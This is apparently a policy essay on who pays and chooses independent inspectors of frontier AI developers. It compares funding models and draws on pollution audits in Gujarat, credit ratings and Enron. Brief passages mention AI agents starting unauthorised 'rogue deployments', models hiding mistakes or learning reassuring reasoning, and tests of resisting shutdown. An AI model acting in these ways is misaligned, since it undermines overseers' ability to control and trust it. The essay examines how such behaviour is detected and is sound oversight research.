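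Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to regulate catastrophic AI risk by default. He proposes that the law require major developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to want those rivals inspected. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. Even then, governments would probably have to cover the largest losses. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident.

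The sceptics are therefore right that insurers are unlikely to act as regulators for catastrophic risks unless governments intervene. Insurers are more likely to play that role for everyday business uses, where claims are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to pay.

### What customers and investors ask for

Business customers mostly want to know whether a system will make mistakes, leak data or do something without permission. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers didn't commit anyone to buying insurance, but another finding also suggests demand. About 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

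Advice to banks suggests what such customers may ask for. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has drafted guidance for financial firms that adopt AI. The draft discusses audit rights, shared audits and certificates. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends an outside assessment when a firm lacks the skills, independence or evidence to do its own. One of its examples is a test of whether an agent can issue an unauthorised refund. But a bank could follow all of this advice without learning whether the model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

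Government buyers could ask for more, because a government has to deal with a disaster whether or not it was the customer. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments recognise private AI standards in their purchasing rules. This could give inspectors steady work, but what they inspected would depend on the standard. If a government required AIUC-1, it would get more tests for leaked data and unauthorised actions, but still no tests of the companies that supply the models.

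Investors also have some reason to want inspections, since a lawsuit like California's could cost a developer its profits. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they too can ignore most of the cost of a catastrophe. Few frontier developers are likely to be short of money, either. According to the L.A. Times, California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who didn't insist on a demanding inspection could probably outbid one who did.

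## Business models: who pays the inspector and who chooses

A developer that wants an inspection usually chooses the inspector and pays for the work. The inspector has a reason to please the developer, which decides whether to hire it again. In other arrangements, someone else pays the inspector, chooses it, or does both. These arrangements differ in who pays, who chooses the inspector, who owns the report, and what happens to the inspector's income after a bad finding.

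### The developer pays

In the most prominent example, Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models and pays it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

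It is less clear who controls the findings. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can report incidents and inform the public, but that no standards exist for how they should report their findings. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic's other evaluators had more limited publication rights than METR. The consulting firm Anthropic pays was then less free to publish than METR, a nonprofit it doesn't pay, although the other partnerships were still at an early stage.

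Even with a fixed fee, a critical report can cost the inspector money. Suppose an inspector will earn $20 million in future profit if a client hires it again, and the chance of that is 90% after a favourable report and 50% after a critical one. The critical report then costs the inspector $8 million in expected profit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC (2026), asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

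Accenture could lose consulting work as well as inspection fees if Faculty published something that put customers off Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on them. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It also expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

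On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The payment condition would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but it would be hard to apply to contract renewals, because a developer can always give another reason for changing inspectors.

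Anthropic's own test of independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does reasonably well on financial dependence, since a large firm with many clients could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a ten-person start-up could. But it still has a growing business that benefits when Anthropic's products sell.

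Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly by the "importance and urgency of this work", and says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, because no such source was ready in September 2026 and waiting for one would have meant doing without the evaluators, but it would be much weaker if the arrangement were still in place in five years.

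### Donors pay

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, and it did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

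METR has also become stricter about its donors. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from AI companies' staff, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

Developers still contribute in other ways, such as by giving METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies usually measure and charge for use of their models. Anthropic has also given six METR employees office space and company hardware. More importantly, developers decide whether to give METR access at all. Even if a bad finding doesn't reduce METR's donations, the developer could respond by ending the access that makes METR worth donating to.

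METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how the need for access can affect an inspection. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR let each of them withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. METR also objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

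METR says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. The most serious concession was allowing companies to withdraw silently, because readers couldn't have known if the company with the worst results had left. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and that some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. Its main conclusion supports this defence, because no company would choose to advertise that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, even if not highly robust ones.

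Donors can also bias an inspector. People who fund METR because they fear losing control of AI may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones, so METR has some reason to err in the opposite direction from Accenture. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have a different complaint, that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Outsiders can best judge both complaints by reading METR's methods and evidence, which is one reason it matters how much METR can publish.

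Grant funding is also hard to expand, and donors can change their minds. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands. Developers, by contrast, can afford as much inspection as they want.

### Selling tools and benchmarks

Some organisations, such as Vals AI and Goodfire, sell a product or a measurement instead of a full inspection. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, does some commissioned work. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and a software-engineering benchmark for METR.

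The customer chooses the testing product, and a customer who also runs it usually owns the result and can keep it private. But nobody needs the developer's permission to run a benchmark on a model that is already on sale, so the maker of a good benchmark can publish scores for models from companies that never hired it.

This model best protects an inspector's independence when the inspector has many customers. If a company has 50 equally large customers and one leaves after a bad result, it loses 2% of its revenue. But an inspector with only a few frontier developers as customers is about as dependent on them as one that sells them inspections. Goodfire is a mixed case because it develops tools and is also one of the four firms that signed evaluation agreements with OpenAI.

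Customers also determine what the tools measure, so this model does little to address risks to third parties. A developer that buys a testing tool, runs it and keeps the result private has not had an outside inspection.

Commercial products can make other inspections cheaper. METR, for example, could buy a benchmark from Epoch instead of building one alone. A company that sells tests to law firms may also develop software and train staff that would help it study more serious hazards, although it doesn't have to use them that way. Epoch lists its clients so readers can look for conflicts of interest themselves, a safeguard that takes little effort and that other sellers could copy.

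### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Public funding suits tests that mainly protect outsiders, since the people who benefit are roughly the people who pay. It also means a developer can't punish an institute by withholding a fee.

A developer may still be able to withhold access. None of the American laws described earlier requires developers to give CAISI access, so a government institute may need good relations with companies as much as METR does. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has the legal power to evaluate the most capable models itself. Institutes normally control their own findings, but governments may have good or bad reasons to keep those findings secret. One good reason is that a report might help an attacker.

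A public institute's income depends on politicians, who may not welcome a finding that embarrasses a company they want to succeed. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that facts about safety are not immune to politics, and gives vaccines as an example. He is criticising proposals for licensed private inspectors, but his point applies at least as strongly to government testers. Supporters of public testing can reply that legislatures can question an institute in ways they can't question a private contractor, and that only governments can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. This is a strong reason to have public institutes, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone.

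Free government tests can take customers from private inspectors only where someone would otherwise have paid. Suppose a biology test costs $5 million. A developer to whom it is worth $1 million would not have bought it, so a free test displaces nothing. If it is worth $6 million to the developer, a private inspector loses a sale. Developers gain little from tests that mainly protect outsiders, so displacement should be smallest for tests of catastrophic hazards and larger for tests of ordinary reliability.

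The limited evidence suggests that public and private inspection can grow together. AISI funds METR, the European AI Office pays METR for advice, and Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture even though government institutes were already testing models. But these cases don't show how many private contracts there would be without the institutes.

Institutes could also train people who later join private inspectors, especially in fields where much of the knowledge is secret. In the short run, though, institutes compete with private inspectors for a small number of specialists, and some trainees may go to developers instead. It is unclear which effect is larger. Either way, institutes help private inspectors when they publish test methods, as CAISI does when it drafts guidance for evaluators.

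### A pooled fund

Developers can pay for inspections without choosing their own inspectors if they put the money into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is inspired by German boiler inspections. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

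Under the proposal, each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put each top company's spending then at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with the audit fees of large American companies. Because the contribution would depend on AI spending, it would give companies no reason to buy a shallower inspection, unlike the surcharge on audit fees that California has considered.

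An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for qualifying as an assessor, approve a range of methods, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors could use a protected channel to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After a set period, a company's assessor would have to hand over to another assessor.

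In the earlier example, a critical report cost the inspector $8 million in expected profit because the client became less likely to rehire the inspector. If a fund decides whether to rehire the inspector without regard to its findings, a critical report costs the inspector nothing. The proposal leaves open who owns the report, but a fund could make publication a condition of payment.

Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that long partnerships can be more efficient than rotation. If a new inspector needs six months to understand a company's systems, it will spend a sixth of a three-year term learning, or half of a one-year term. Short terms would therefore protect independence, but inspectors would spend much of each term without knowing the systems well.

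A bigger problem is that developers could stop contributing. If one of four equal contributors left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, and the company that most needs inspecting might escape inspection. The fund's managers would then have a reason to avoid harsh inspectors, although a weaker one than an inspector has to be lenient when its client pays it directly.

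Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being inspected, to provide the initial funding. They rely on an independent nonprofit to keep those companies at a distance, and later on liability law and insurance discounts to make participation worthwhile. The nonprofit would help, but liability and insurance are weakest for catastrophes, so they seem unlikely to keep companies contributing when the fund matters most. A law requiring every large developer to contribute would be more reliable.

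A fund also concentrates power. If its managers favour a poor method, every company gets the same poor inspection, and an inspector who disagrees with them has nobody else to work for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight when discussing embedded evaluators. The fund could reduce this danger by hiring several inspectors with different methods.

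### Regulatory markets

A regulatory market leaves the developer with a choice of inspector but has the government decide who may compete and what they must achieve. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, described this approach for AI in 2023. In June 2025 Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, introduced a similar scheme using IVOs. As Scholl outlines it, Fathom's version works like this:

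1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes. It might, for example, set a maximum rate at which agents break into outside systems, without prescribing how to measure or prevent break-ins.
2. It licenses several IVOs to check whether developers meet the standards.
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these IVOs. In return, it is partly protected from some kinds of lawsuit.
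4. If an IVO fails to secure the outcomes, the government can take away its licence.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that detailed rules tend to reward correct procedure instead of good results. Fathom expects competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) to lead them to keep improving their tests. Developers might join the scheme to attract customers or get insurance.

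The two proposals differ on punishment. Scholl writes that the private regulators proposed by Hadfield and Clark could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without giving up their income from it, whereas Fathom's IVOs could not. If an inspection finds a serious fault that the developer could fix in a month, a private regulator could fine the developer and keep inspecting it. An IVO can refuse a certificate, but it may lose the client by doing so. The power to fine is therefore useful, although less so if the developer can move to a regulator that fines less.

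Scholl thinks competition would make IVOs worse. In his view, they would check only the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price, much as government-approved credit-rating agencies gave banks the ratings they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, agrees that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff", but he sees this as the reason for government oversight. He thinks an IVO should fear losing its licence if it passes unsafe systems.

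Whether that fear is enough depends on how often failures become visible. If an IVO wrongly certifies systems that promise customers the wrong refunds, complaints will soon expose it. If it instead wrongly certifies five developers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% a year. The IVO would then operate for about 20 years on average before a catastrophe exposed its error. By then its managers would probably have retired, and taking away the licence would do nothing for the victims. For rare hazards, the government would have to judge IVOs on something it can observe sooner, such as near misses or the quality of their tests.

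Assigning inspectors at random, a version of an idea California is considering, would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This is true if every inspector gets the same amount of work regardless of quality, but inspectors could compete for the government's approval instead of the developer's. For instance, an agency could give each inspector models with planted faults and assign more work to the inspectors that found the most faults. Rewarding skill at finding planted faults is better than rewarding leniency, though the faults the agency knows how to plant may differ from the ones that matter.

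A voluntary scheme also needs developers to join. Panellists at Fathom's February 2026 workshop in Paris said industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough and venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. Protection from lawsuits might attract developers, but California removed it from SB 813. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft, also provides for IVOs. OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors it supports that provision.

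### How the models compare

The table describes existing arrangements as they worked in late 2026 and the pooled fund and Fathom's regulatory market as their advocates propose them.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Who owns the report | Inspector's income after a bad finding | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract | The client may not renew | The inspector has a reason to please its client |
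| Grant-funded, no fee | Donors, with free model access from developers | The developer, though the inspector can decline | The inspector, subject to redactions | Donations can continue, but access may end | Depends on developers' goodwill and is hard to expand |
| Tools and benchmarks | Customers | Customers | Usually whoever runs the test | One customer among many may leave | Measures what customers want to know |
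| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, often with the developer's consent | The government | The developer can't cut it, but politicians can | Political pressure |
| Pooled fund | Several developers together | The fund | Not settled | Unaffected, unless developers leave the fund | Developers can stop contributing |
| Regulatory market (Fathom's version) | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Depends on the licence and contract | The client may switch to a more lenient IVO | Losing a licence comes too late to deter rare disasters |

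## Whether an inspector paid by the inspected tells the truth

An inspector has a reason to be lenient with a client who pays it, but it may not be, because inspectors also care about their reputations and, in many cases, about the truth. There seems to be no study of how payment affects the findings of AI inspectors, so the best evidence comes from other industries, above all from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

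### Why findings might drift towards leniency

The argument that inspectors will be captured by their clients has four steps:

1. The inspected company chooses its inspector, so it can avoid those with a reputation for harsh reports.
2. The inspector wants to work for the company again.
3. If the inspector overlooks a fault, nobody may find out for years, so leniency costs it little in the meantime.
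4. Findings therefore become more lenient over time.

Inspections can become more lenient overall without any inspector lying or changing its standards. Suppose a strict inspector and a lenient one start with ten clients each, and every year 60% of the strict inspector's clients renew, compared with 90% of the lenient one's. After five years the lenient inspector still has about six of its clients and the strict one has fewer than one, so most of the remaining inspections are lenient.

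Even inspectors at a nonprofit that charges nothing can be captured by the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie point out that inspectors may own shares in those companies, especially if they used to work there and can't yet sell the shares. They may also hope for a job there later.

How far payment by the developer biases an inspector's findings depends on the market. A developer that wants to convince sceptics may prefer a strict inspector, because a lenient one's approval would persuade them less. An inspector with many clients can withstand losing one, and customers will soon expose an inspector who overlooks faults that appear in everyday use.

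### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a market where they could compare auditors' reports with the truth. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator.

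Under the system's rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. The rest got a package of changes:

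- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

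Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

These checks showed that the old system was producing false reports. For dust and other airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

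The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. If auditors rarely reported legal readings as excessive, the published figures imply that the false-pass rate (here, the share of excessive readings reported as legal) fell from about 65% to about 14%. Some cheating probably continued, because auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

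In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. They find that a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it worked under the new system, so a better group of auditors doesn't fully explain the results.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

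The dirtiest plants probably improved most because honest reports exposed them to the regulator's penalties. In more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly above the limit.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

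### How banks shopped for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. According to Scholl, if an analyst thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank would go to a more compliant agency.

Shopping for ratings makes them less reliable even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a bad package the top rating 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that can try three agencies and hide the ratings it dislikes has about a 49% chance of getting the top rating for a bad package (1 − 0.8^3). Agencies that want the business also have a reason to become less strict.

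Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest rating agencies did respond to this incentive. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt packages more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency seems to have had better information than its ratings conveyed. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This is close to direct evidence that inspectors care about repeat business, although the companies were not assigned at random.

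### What Enron's auditor shows about reputation

Reputation should restrain an auditor, because a report from a firm known for missing fraud is worth little. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had a valuable reputation to protect. But it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud.

Andersen's customers eventually abandoned it, so the threat of losing them was real, but it didn't prevent the failure. One likely reason is that the staff who deal with a client benefit from its fees immediately, while the whole firm bears the loss if a scandal follows years later. As a single, notorious case, Andersen shows that a good reputation can fail to restrain an auditor, but not how often this happens.

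The threat may have weakened since. Scholl argues that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

### How well these cases carry over to AI

AI inspection most closely resembles credit rating. In both markets, a few sellers pay a few specialists for judgements that most buyers can't check, and serious errors may take years to appear. Developers may have more power over their inspectors than banks had over rating agencies, since an inspector of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. If it lost one, it could lose a large part of its income or of the models it studies.

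When there are few inspectors, developers find it harder to shop for a lenient one, because a developer that drops a respected evaluator may not find another with the same skills and will probably have to explain the decision. But a bad inspector is also harder to replace, as happened with accounting firms. If only two organisations can run a demanding test, a government will hesitate to ban either.

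In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods as the auditors, but AI inspectors have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. If one inspector finds that a model gives little help with biological weapons and another disagrees, both may be honest. They may have used different questions, or one may have tried harder to draw out what the model knows. This leaves more room for leniency than in pollution audits, since an AI inspector can choose an easier test or interpret an ambiguous result generously without inventing a number.

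The other difference is that Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected. Few authorities have comparable power over a frontier developer, so honest findings might change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

AI inspectors have also published unwelcome findings. METR, for instance, criticised Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. However, METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so this is weak evidence about inspectors paid by the companies they inspect. Published criticism also doesn't reveal what other criticisms inspectors decided not to make.

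### Scholl and Freedman on licensed inspectors

In 2026, Scholl and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, disagreed about whether government licences could solve these problems. Freedman argued in the publication Transformer that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The inspectors would establish what a model can do, and elected officials would decide how to respond.

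A dispute over one of Anthropic's models shows why independent testing is attractive. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the federal government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, days after the model's launch. Anthropic disputed the danger and said that rival models could do the same thing. The article argues that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

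Scholl calls the hoped-for insulation "fanciful". He is right that people can reject well-established facts for political reasons, but this is a weak objection to establishing the facts, because a government and a developer would argue less productively without them.

Scholl's objection about money is much stronger. An IVO that Anthropic had chosen and paid could hardly be a neutral judge of Fable 5. He adds that customers may not correct the problem. Building buyers usually want strict fire codes because they don't want their building to burn down. But with AI, other people would bear much of the risk, so some customers might prefer a developer with a minimal inspection, seeing it as a sign that the company concentrates on features.

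Freedman expects the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs honest, but the rating agencies had government approval too. Scholl says the agencies had no reason to behave differently, because refusing to cooperate would have lost them business at once, while the penalties came a decade or so later and never threatened their survival. Supporters of licensing need to explain how a regulator would catch a lenient IVO early and why it would be willing to close one.

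Lawmakers are adopting this model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot scheme. If each wrongly passed 20% of unsafe systems, a developer that could quietly try all five would have a 67% chance of getting an unsafe system certified. The article proposes replacing developer-chosen inspectors with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This incentive works better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer.

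### What inspectors say about the pressure

Some inspectors describe the pressure themselves. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving unsaid as a result.

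These statements are credible because they don't flatter the people making them. METR's experience also shows that the pressure doesn't depend on a fee. The statements show that inspectors feel pressure, but not how much it changes their reports. An inspector also has legitimate reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that assessors who come only because the law requires it may struggle to get the cooperation they need to bring deeper changes.

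A developer's own staff may also face pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If employees become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, even a fully independent inspector will learn less.

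In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluators, examines the personal and financial ties of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He finds that many belong to a network funded by donors in effective altruism, a movement that gives heavily to AI safety, and that people move between these groups and AI companies. For example, the head of Guidelight was formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties could bias a report, but they don't show that any report is biased, and with so few specialists some ties are unavoidable. A former employee may even judge a company more harshly than a stranger would. But readers can't tell which way a tie has influenced a report, which is a good reason to limit the closest ones.

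### Remedies and the evidence for them

Re-checking an inspector's work has some of the best support. If the engineers in Gujarat picked each reading independently, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one re-measured. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent re-check elsewhere. Inspectors of AI systems could keep a frozen copy of the model and let a second team rerun a random sample of the tests. This should catch invented or miscounted results, but the second team would have to design some tests of its own to catch an inspector who left out the hardest tests. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

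The Gujarat experiment is evidence for random assignment only as part of the package of reforms, and that market had 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year. In AI, there might be only one or two qualified biology testers without a conflict of interest to choose from. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI inspector would. Random assignment is therefore most practical for common tests that many firms can run.

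The evidence suggests that rotating auditors isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotation would be more useful if someone other than the developer chose the next auditor, because that auditor could then report what its predecessor missed without risking its next contract.

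Revocable licences also existed in Gujarat, but auditors had little to fear. The regulator thought their reports were so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. In the earlier example of an inspector whose client might not renew, a critical report cost the inspector $8 million in expected profit. If losing its licence would cost it $50 million, the threat would outweigh that loss only if the inspector expected more than a 16% chance of losing the licence for being lenient. A regulator could create that risk by re-checking reports often, but probably not by acting only after disasters.

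A cheaper reform targets shopping for favorable reports. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to require payment upfront. AI developers could similarly pay in advance and register each inspection before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared. A developer could still choose a lenient inspector, but would find it harder to hire five inspectors and publish only the best result.

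Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy to adopt, and perhaps the weakest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict rules for its members don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that the rules require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. The Forum could close those gaps by rewriting the rules, but it would have much more difficulty with another problem he raises, the hope of future access. Almost every evaluator has that hope, so disclosing it wouldn't help a reader decide which reports to trust.

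## What inspectors may see and what they may publish

An inspector with no reason to be lenient can still miss a problem because the developer didn't let her see it, or find one and be unable to tell anybody. Private contracts mostly determine what inspectors can see and publish. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor and that the public rarely sees the terms. They also report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In late 2026, some of the terms at OpenAI became public, so outsiders could compare what inspectors got with what the company had promised.

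### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose a developer says that its new model doesn't hide its mistakes from users.

An inspector who can only query the finished model might test the claim that it admits its mistakes by giving it tasks it is likely to get wrong and counting how often it does so. If it hides mistakes, she has disproved the claim and needs no further access. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because the result depends on how hard she tried to catch it hiding them. OpenAI similarly says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that a claim about a model's dangerous abilities is only as strong as the effort to draw them out. The inspector also can't learn from queries why the model behaves well, or whether the company's staff use a different version.

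Earlier checkpoints let the inspector follow the behaviour over time. If the model hid mistakes halfway through training and later stopped, she would want to know what changed. Testing more checkpoints makes her less likely to miss a short-lived behaviour. If the developer saved 100 checkpoints and the behaviour is visible in ten consecutive ones, testing every tenth checkpoint is certain to include one of the ten, while testing every 25th has only a 40% chance. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run and querying the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the inspector can follow up on odd answers, but Apollo thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests right away.

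Training data and logs show what the training rewarded. If the inspector found that the model earned high rewards for answers that concealed errors, she could ask whether one faulty dataset was responsible or many parts of the training contributed. Apollo expects a single fault to be easier to fix, and worries that developers under pressure will be too quick to blame one. Logs can also show whether a model was trained for a particular test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, who argues that only such records can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

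Records of the developer's decisions also show how it responded to warning signs. Suppose staff noticed the model reasoning about how to hide an error and responded by training it on reasoning that looked better. This may be sensible once, but doing it twenty times could teach the model to produce reassuring reasoning while the behaviour continues. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

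An inspector can learn where to look by interviewing staff. An engineer may know that her team rushed a test or argued about a result, even if no log records it. But people forget, repeat rumours and protect their friends, so the inspector usually has to check what she hears against records.

An inspector who works continuously inside a company can see how staff use an internal model, notice when a safeguard changes, and ask for documents that nobody thought to offer her, while the company is still making its decisions. However, being on site gives her little advantage over working remotely if she can't read the company's records or talk freely to its staff.

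The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade the confidence an audit can justify, so they only roughly match these kinds of access:

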